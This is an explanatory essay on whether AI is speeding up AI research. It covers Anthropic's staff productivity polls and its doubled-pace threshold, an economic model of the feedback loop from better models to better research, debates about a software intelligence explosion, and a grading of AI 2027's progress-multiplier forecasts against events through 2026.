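In March 2026 Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. About 130 people answered, and the geometric mean, which a few extreme answers distort less than they would an ordinary average, was about fourfold. Staff had reported smaller gains from Opus 4.6. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes figures from its model card that ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

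The poll was informal and voluntary, and ran on Slack. Employees picked from a list of options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which could have lowered their answers. Anthropic did not expect such quick reactions to be reliable, partly because many employees now do different work than they did when models were less capable.

Even if the fourfold gain in output is right, Anthropic estimated that it would less than double the pace of progress, because promising ideas still need compute for large-scale tests. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain of about 40-fold.

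The card does not give the elasticity behind this estimate, but a simple formula gives a rough idea of it. Suppose that the pace of progress, $P$, depends on researcher output, $U$, as

$$P = U^{\epsilon}$$

where both equal 1 without AI help and $\epsilon$ is the elasticity. If a 40-fold gain in output doubles the pace, $\epsilon$ is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula for research speed uses 0.55 instead, with very different results.

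| Elasticity | Speed-up from fourfold output | Output needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19, implied by Anthropic's estimate | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| 0.55, from Greenblatt's formula | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

This difference arises partly because Greenblatt's formula covers research speed, while Anthropic's threshold covers AI progress as a whole. Overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, which faster researchers do little to speed up. Greenblatt estimates that fourfold output makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold but much closer to it than 1.3.

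If Greenblatt is right, a somewhat better research assistant could be enough for Anthropic to reach the doubled pace, whereas Anthropic's view implies that its staff would need to become ten times as productive as they already say they are. The poll cannot settle this because the disagreement is about how far extra labour can replace experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### The verdicts from May to July

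Anthropic did not need to run the full test again in May because, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that model did not advance the company's capability frontier, meaning the best performance of any of its models. Claude Mythos 5 advanced the frontier in June, and Claude Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 in July. The scores below come from different editions of Anthropic's index, so small differences between them mean little.

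| Model | Date in 2026 | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 |

For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The model was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, whereas progress that kept getting faster would have widened the gap. But the two months between the models were too short for a clear result. Starting from Mythos Preview's score, the old pace of 15.7 points a year would have led to about 161.0 in June, and twice that pace to about 163.7. The 95% range for Mythos 5, 157.3 to 165.4, includes both.

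Opus 5 allows a slightly better check. By late July, the old pace would have led to a score of about 162.9 and a doubled pace to about 167.6. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% range of 158.0 to 167.3. The best guess is that Anthropic made a one-off jump in April and then returned to roughly its old pace. A sustained doubled pace remains possible, since Mythos Preview's starting score was also uncertain.

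Opus 5 also casts some doubt on the idea that Mythos Preview scored higher only because it was larger. It was the first Opus model above the old trend line, and it scored 6.6 points more than Opus 4.8, which was released only eight weeks earlier. Whatever produced the jump had reached Anthropic's main product line by July. The 6.6-point figure is uncertain because Anthropic calculated Opus 4.8's score from just 11 benchmarks. On Epoch's public index, the gain was 3.9 points.

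Anthropic did not regard this as a further change in the slope, although it called the picture inconclusive. It treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope calculation, even though Opus 5 nominally had the company's highest score. Its lead over Mythos 5 was less than one point, far smaller than the error range of either model's score.

Anthropic also based its July verdict on internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how much research work uses AI. It concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mostly by helping with engineering, but had not doubled the overall pace of progress. It publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. The company also would have expected its staff to adopt Opus 5 more than they had if it were a much better research assistant than Mythos 5.

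### How long is "sustained", and who decides?

The April card's definition does not require a doubling to last. Anthropic's June and July verdicts refer to a "sustained" doubling, but the July card does not say how many months or models that means. A minimum length makes sense, because a single release can make a trend look much steeper than it is. Without a fixed number, however, Anthropic can decide after seeing the results that a doubling has not lasted long enough.

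The missing number matters because Anthropic's pace may have stayed high for about a year. METR later estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one. This is close to the ratio of 2.0 that Anthropic found in April when it set the breakpoint at Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. METR's estimate seems to conflict with the return to the old pace between April and July, but its data also covered unreleased models, which may have brought another jump. If the faster pace has lasted this long, the test depends almost entirely on whether AI caused it.

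Anthropic's own staff make that decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how each new model affects the company's risk assessment, using internal evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. Anthropic says METR's testing of Mythos 5 supported its conclusion, and it reported in September that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were also consistent with its assessment. But testing what a model can do doesn't show how much it sped up the work on its successor.

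Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report, although it removed nothing. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board, can request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the trust had not done so and argues that it should at least do so next time.

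Smaller effects would be hard to detect, even for an impartial judge. If AI made progress 1.3 times as fast, as Anthropic's estimate implies, Anthropic's index would rise by an extra 4.7 points a year. That is about the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone, so the effect could take a year to detect. Even a 1.9-fold speed-up due entirely to AI would fall below the threshold of a doubled pace, though Anthropic would then make a year's progress in just over six months.

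## An economic model of the feedback from better models to better research

Progress may or may not keep accelerating after it reaches Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace. Better models could speed up research once and then have little further effect, or each new model could speed up work on the next. Which happens depends on how much better models improve research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of this feedback with an economic model and found that it is probably too weak at present for progress to keep speeding up by itself. But several of the numbers behind their estimate are little better than guesses.

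Many technologies help improve the tools used to develop them, so finding this feedback in AI is little evidence that AI will improve explosively. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, but this has not made chips improve explosively.

### Ideas get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to AI. In their version, the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency depends on the amount of research labour and the level of efficiency already reached. A higher level can help researchers, because they can build on earlier discoveries, or hinder them, because they have already made the easy ones.

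The elasticity φ measures the balance between the two. It is the percentage change in the yearly improvement when efficiency rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. If φ is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers add twice as much to it each year as before. The growth rate still halves, because efficiency is now four times as high. A laboratory whose efficiency used to grow by 40% a year would now see it grow by 20%, and would need more researchers to get back to 40%.

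If φ were above 1, growth would speed up even without more researchers. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1. Progress therefore slows unless research effort keeps growing or something else offsets the slowdown.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI could be that other source of help. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help find better algorithms. Suppose a discovery raises efficiency by 1%. Models become more capable, research effort rises, and efficiency improves further. If the further improvement is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last, and progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. If it is less than 1%, the rounds shrink and the effect dies away.

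In symbols, progress accelerates by itself if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency grows when research effort grows by 1%.
- $e$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%.
- $c$ is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

Research effort here combines people, AI agents and experimental compute into one quantity. The product $rec$ is the strength of the loop.

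The return to research, $r$ = λ/(1 − φ), already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If 1% more research effort raises the yearly improvement by λ%, the original condition is φ + λ$ec$ > 1, where φ reflects the effect of past discoveries on research and λ$ec$ reflects the effect of better models. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the shorter form, $rec$ > 1.

### The calibration

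Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. They assume that efficiency triples each year, following *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and that research effort also triples, based on growth in laboratory staff and in the world's stock of AI chips. This makes $r$ equal to 1. The comparison works only while growth is steady, so it would become less reliable when growth began to accelerate.

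The estimate of $c$ comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with their training compute, treating a doubling of efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of compute. The result is about 6.5, which means that each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points. This value assumes that capability is the exponential of the ECI score, so each extra point raises capability by the same proportion. A different capability scale would change $e$ and $c$ in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged.

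There is almost no direct evidence on $e$, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, $e$ must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

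The gains since early 2025 do not meet this condition. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no speed-up at the start of this period and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported at the end. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. To meet the condition, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

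They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But two members of the team write in a METR note that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft.

### How firm the result is

The table shows the loop strength for three sizes of gain over the same 16 points. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in METR's survey, 2.8-fold is Kwa's first estimate for Anthropic, and fourfold is the figure from Anthropic's staff. The last column uses a higher estimate of efficiency growth, which covers the whole development process, not just pre-training.

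| Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2.8 times | 6% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Tenfold growth raises $r$ to about 2.1 and lowers the required gain from 15% to 7% per point. The fourfold figure then meets this requirement, so replacing one published estimate with another reverses the conclusion.

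There are two good reasons to doubt that the fourfold figure should pass, though. First, it describes people's output, which by Greenblatt's formula corresponds to only about 2.1 times the research effort, close to the top row of the table. Second, the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 3 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own index. If the gap is similar on the public index, the fourfold gain should be spread over 19 points instead of 16, which makes it just over 7% per point, almost exactly the lower threshold.

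Tenfold annual efficiency growth is also hard to reconcile with $c = 6.5$. At that value, the recent rise of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to effective compute growing 8.6-fold a year. Better methods would account for the whole rise, and larger training runs would contribute nothing. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it is still growing fourfold while efficiency grows tenfold, effective compute grows 40-fold a year, and a 14-point rise implies that $c$ is about 3.8. The threshold is then 13% per point, which the fourfold figure again fails to meet.

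However, training compute may have grown much more slowly in recent years. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and few reliable figures exist for models since 2024. If training compute barely grew, tenfold efficiency growth and a $c$ of about 6 are consistent with each other. A laboratory could largely settle this by publishing how much compute it used to train each model.

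Other plausible inputs make the condition much harder to meet. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pre-training efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale, which would raise the required gain to 18% and 42% per point, respectively. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year, because laboratories now run so many agents. If agents take up a tenth of research spending and their use grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows 4.3-fold. If efficiency still only triples, $r$ falls to 0.76 and the required gain rises to 20%.

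The 9% is also an average, and the latest models may have helped more per point than earlier ones. For example, if research effort had doubled over the first 10 points and doubled again over the last 6, the recent gain would be almost 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

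METR's survey gives less reason to expect this. Its respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. At 14 points a year, the multiplier grew by about 3% per point in the first year and would grow by less than 2% per point in the second. However, most respondents do not work at frontier laboratories.

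Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating $e$ from spending. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more agents. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, $e$ equals that percentage multiplied by the agents' share of its research spending. At 30%, the laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on agents for the loop to become self-sustaining. At 15%, spending the whole budget on agents would only just reach that threshold. No laboratory publishes this share, and the studies predate coding agents.

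The basic condition also leaves out some feedback loops. If AI makes models cheaper to run, a laboratory can run more agents on the same chips, and those agents can do more research. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. The strengths of these loops add together, so a core loop with a strength of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from other loops to reach 1. METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests that the loop through cheaper agents is weak for now, because spending more on agents brought steeply diminishing returns. The loop through revenue is harder to measure, partly because investors provide most of the money that laboratories spend.

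The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop falls short today. It is somewhat better evidence that the gap could close within a few years if research effort is becoming more responsive to capability. The METR note says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

### Three ways the pace could rise

AI can still affect the pace of progress when the loop strength is below 1. Automation could bring a one-off speed-up, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or self-sustaining acceleration. The invented figures below show the yearly gain in ECI points for a laboratory that used to gain 14 points a year.

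| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Lasting higher rate | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 18 | 24 | 32 | 43 |

The laboratory has gained 42 points after two years in every case, but after four years it has gained 70, 84 or 117, depending on the case. A large gain soon after automation is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, which may start more slowly than the alternatives.

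The one-off case could still bring a large speedup. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In that calculation, if AI fully automated AI research and $r$ were only 0.7, the first year would bring 3.5 years' worth of progress at the old pace, even with no growth in compute.

Most of this comes from the size of the initial jump. The note uses the model from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which full automation means a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Progress speeds up sharply when these systems arrive. After that, each doubling of software efficiency roughly doubles the AI workforce, so whether progress speeds up further depends only on whether $r$ is above 1. If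 $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The estimate of 3.5 years is probably too high for a real company. It assumes a jump from no AI help to full automation, but earlier models would already have found many of the easier improvements. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 2.5 years. In the economic model, half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from compute. If compute stops growing, all progress has to come from software, so 3.5 years' worth of progress would require the software improvements that used to take seven years.

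Greenblatt and Eli Lifland defend the idea of a large jump with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with fewer researchers and less time than today's laboratories but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with a huge, fast AI workforce to make much more.

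But losing workers can slow research more than gaining them speeds it up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, and equal weights on both, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its original level, while raising labour tenfold increases effort to only 1.8 times that level. Someone could therefore accept that the slow company would do badly and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

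Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that compute keeps growing, which makes a lasting higher rate more likely. Every 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a series of smaller gains. With a loop strength of 0.56, the original gain and those that follow add up to 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …, or about 2.3%. Efficiency would eventually grow at least 2.3 times as fast as it would with no feedback, without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. At a strength of 0.28, it would grow at least 1.4 times as fast.

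METR's report on Anthropic may describe an effect of this size. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused roughly 80% of the company's recent acceleration. If the pace rose 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Either a loop strength well below 1 or the early stages of a self-sustaining acceleration could produce that speedup.

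The growth of the human population shows what acceleration looks like when $r$ is above 1. As Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains, a larger population thought of better farming methods, which fed more people. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. Such a process can still stop, because returns eventually diminish.

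### The case for a software explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all AI research, better software alone could plausibly produce self-sustaining acceleration, even with a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson base their case on the speed of past software progress. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months for image recognition, every 8 months for language models, and every 4 to 6 months for translation. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved even faster, about every 3.6 months, though some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months for language models, or fourfold growth a year. They think this is probably faster than research effort grew, which would put $r$ above 1.

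The value of $r$ depends on what counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers as a proxy. If efficiency grows fourfold a year while the number of researchers doubles, $r$ is 2. If research effort also includes compute, and the total triples each year, $r$ is about 1.3. Past progress may have come more from the extra chips than from the extra people. If so, adding many AI researchers without new chips would achieve less than Eth and Davidson estimate.

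They take this objection seriously, along with the problem that training each new generation could take months. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so both could become progressively shorter. Suppose efficiency rises fourfold between two generations and $c$ is 6.5. A laboratory that kept its training run at three months would add about 9 ECI points. If it cut the run to six weeks, it would still double the effective compute and add about 4.5 points.

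The need for ever-larger training runs is a more serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute also grows, so capability would stagnate if compute stopped growing. But laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they or their AI systems might look for a different kind of improvement.

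### The case for a loop that loses strength

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but friction keeps weakening the feedback loop. He argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement becomes explosive only if models keep improving themselves, each improvement is bigger than the last, and nothing weakens the process.

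Lambert's main doubt is whether the research that agents can automate is broad enough. An agent can lower a model's error on a fixed test, but lower error does not always make the model more useful. Good researchers have to combine many ideas without damaging the model's other abilities, and Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last few percent of performance. During his doctorate, researchers had high hopes for AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

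He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think up 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest similar solutions, and people still decide which projects get compute. In the model, these limits keep $e$ low, meaning that research effort rises much less than capability.

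Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is hard to test without choosing a scale, because linear growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length. He expects large gains from automated engineering, which he says will bring fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experiments. His forecast is closer to a one-off speed-up or a lasting higher rate than to no effect.

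Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means that its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger, or 3.6 times if research effort doubled instead of quadrupled. The change that METR's respondents reported between 2025 and 2026 gives a factor of about 5, at the optimistic end of Naam's range. His estimate is therefore reasonable if one distrusts the reports of Anthropic's staff, but it is subject to the same uncertainty about $r$ and $c$.

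The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Both Naam and Cunningham et al. estimate today's feedback loop, in which people still do much of the work, while Eth and Davidson describe a later one in which AI does everything. The loop could be weak now and still become strong after full automation. The most important disagreement is whether AI will take over the remaining human work, especially choosing what to try. Lambert thinks the best researchers' intuition will remain a bottleneck. If he is right, the conditions for Eth and Davidson's scenario may not arrive for a long time.

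### Narrow and broad gains

The feedback loop depends on models getting better at AI research, which could happen without as much improvement at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes models useful across the economy. In their model, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency depends on narrow capability, not broad capability.

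Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and now grows ninefold, which is two triplings a year. If each tripling now adds only half as much to broad capability as before, models' usefulness to a lawyer or a nurse improves no faster than it would have anyway, even though the laboratory's algorithms are improving twice as fast.

This could happen because models learn fastest where a computer can check their answers. Naam expects superhuman AI in such areas, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, and points out that it already exists in chess and Go. He does not expect the same methods to give models superhuman judgement everywhere. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) also disputes the assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates its own research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people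 make it a target.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is one of the areas where models can learn quickly. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he says progress in AI resembles the kind of mathematics that models do well, because persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields help in both. Automated researchers could also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than laboratories have now, and so extend training to more subjects.

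Patel's argument is stronger for improving training code, where a test takes minutes, than for inventing a new kind of model. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a system built only to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

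## The speed-up predicted by AI 2027, compared with the record

An economic model can show the conditions under which AI would keep speeding up its own development, but not when this would happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and numbers in a month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company whose models gradually take over its research. It came out in April 2025, so we can now compare it with more than a year of events. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

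### The progress multiplier

The scenario's central number is the "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier measures the speed-up in research, including the time experiments take to run, but excludes gains from extra computing power, which Kokotajlo and colleagues credit with about half of AI progress.

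If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, only half of progress speeds up. The last column below applies that rule to the scenario's multipliers.

| Date | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 times |
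| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 13 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 times |

A high multiplier does not mean progress can continue at that speed for long. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year without AI help. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but the company would also reach diminishing returns 100 times sooner.

In AI 2027, a higher multiplier does not always mean a shorter cycle. OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025, is refining Agent-2 in January 2027, and has Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 in September. The last gap is three times as long as the one before it, even though the multiplier rises from 4 to 50. Compute is so scarce by then that the company keeps training its existing model instead of starting another giant run. It also keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and releases only a smaller version of Agent-3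 in July, so its public releases would not show most of the acceleration.

In August 2026 the AI 2027 team changed its forecasting model to include the training needed to put better algorithms to use, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses mathematics to reach the related conclusion that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

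### Where the multipliers came from

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they chose the larger multipliers. They start with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 of these agents for every researcher it has. Coding then takes almost no time, but experiments still have to run and people still have to decide what to try. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much the extra coding labour would help with these bottlenecks.

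| Effect of superhuman coders | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project more of the chips | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by copies of one model | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these give a multiplier of about 5.8, which AI 2027 lowers to 5 and calls "just a guess". Extending the method to an AI that could do all research tasks gives a multiplier of 417. AI 2027 rejects that figure as too high, and acknowledges that this is a reason to suspect the 5.8 as well.

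For the AI that does all research, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on small surveys instead. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more compute, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted for having more workers, making them all as good as the best one, and losing diversity, which brought the total speed-up to 26 times.

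The first step depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal weights, researchers working 30 times as fast would make progress 1.9 times as fast, rather than 7 times. The evidence on that elasticity is too weak to rule out either figure.

A second calculation used a survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies. They estimated how much faster AI would advance if their company had 30 copies of each employee, all working at 30 times normal speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, and after adjustments the result was a 24-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two calculations agreed, and settled on 25. But both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and that factor comes from a survey of eight of their friends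 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

These guesses largely determine the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that does all research. With a multiplier rising from 5 to 25, that work takes about four months. If the multiplier rose only from 2 to 5, it would take about 15 months.

AI 2027 also responds to the objection that Amdahl's law caps the speed-up. The law limits how fast a company can finish a fixed list of tasks, but AI could change the list. If it chose experiments that were twice as informative, progress could double even if no experiment ran faster. This is a good reply in principle, though it depends on AI developing better research judgement than people have.

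### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A pace of 50% would mean that events had taken twice as long as predicted.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
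| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Path from the group's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Research speed-up from AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind, by the group's own estimate |

The time-horizon result depends on which prediction one uses. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph originally published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error.

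The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, again depending on the method. This does not necessarily mean progress had sped up since February, because the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 compute figures. It used a single figure of about 75% for its forecasts.

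Forecasters who weren't defending a scenario also had mixed results. A 2025 survey, which Epoch AI says helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", asked people to predict the state of AI at year-end. Respondents expected a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88%, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

### A prediction can be on pace for the wrong reason

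The grades so far mostly test trends that do not depend on AI speeding up research. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their *AI 2027* forecasts up to the end of 2026 largely on straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. In their scenario, AI-driven research starts to change these trends substantially only in 2027. Someone who accepted the straight-line trends but expected no acceleration could have made many of the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

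Among the graded quantities, only the research speed-up directly concerns whether AI speeds up AI research, and nobody observed it. The AI Futures Project graded it by comparing its old estimate with a newer one. It had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR's first trial found that programmers were slower with AI, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. One member wrote in reply to a reader that they wished they had better estimates.

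AI 2027 put the multiplier at 1.9 by the end of 2026. Outside estimates fall on both sides of that. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, which by his formula makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. METR's later guess about Anthropic implies that AI made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of that progress normally comes from algorithms, the multiplier would be 2.4.

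Public capability scores can't settle this either. A multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 would have raised the overall pace by at most a quarter, and the uncertainty in recent scores could hide a change of that size. A speed-up would be much easier to detect if the multiplier reached 10, as it does in the scenario in June 2027.

Assuming that later events will be late by the same proportion is also risky. At 75% of the scenario's pace since April 2025, the tenfold multiplier would arrive in early 2028. But if better models speed up research less than the scenario assumes, revenue and benchmark scores could keep rising at about 75% of the predicted pace while the tenfold multiplier arrived many years late or never.

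### A forecast from coding uplift

For its August update, the AI Futures Project made a new forecast of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It based the forecast on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the forecast tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

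$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is today's uplift, $t$ is the number of months from now and $d$ is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The table shows how the arrival date changes when one of his estimates changes.

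| Assumptions | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The median uplift in the group's full model is 32. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because it comes from METR's second trial, which probably underestimated the gain.

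The doubling time is based mainly on Anthropic's staff surveys. In September 2025, the median uplift reported by 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users was 1.25, and in April 2026 the average in a broader poll was 4. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, then to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

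Kokotajlo argues that even if staff exaggerate, the doubling time will be about right unless they exaggerate more than they used to. This is true if they inflate uplift minus one by the same factor each time. If they instead inflate the whole uplift by a factor of 1.2, the true figures would be about 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus one would have doubled every five weeks or so. When the starting uplift is so close to 1, a small error changes the doubling time a lot. The two polls also asked different groups and used different averages.

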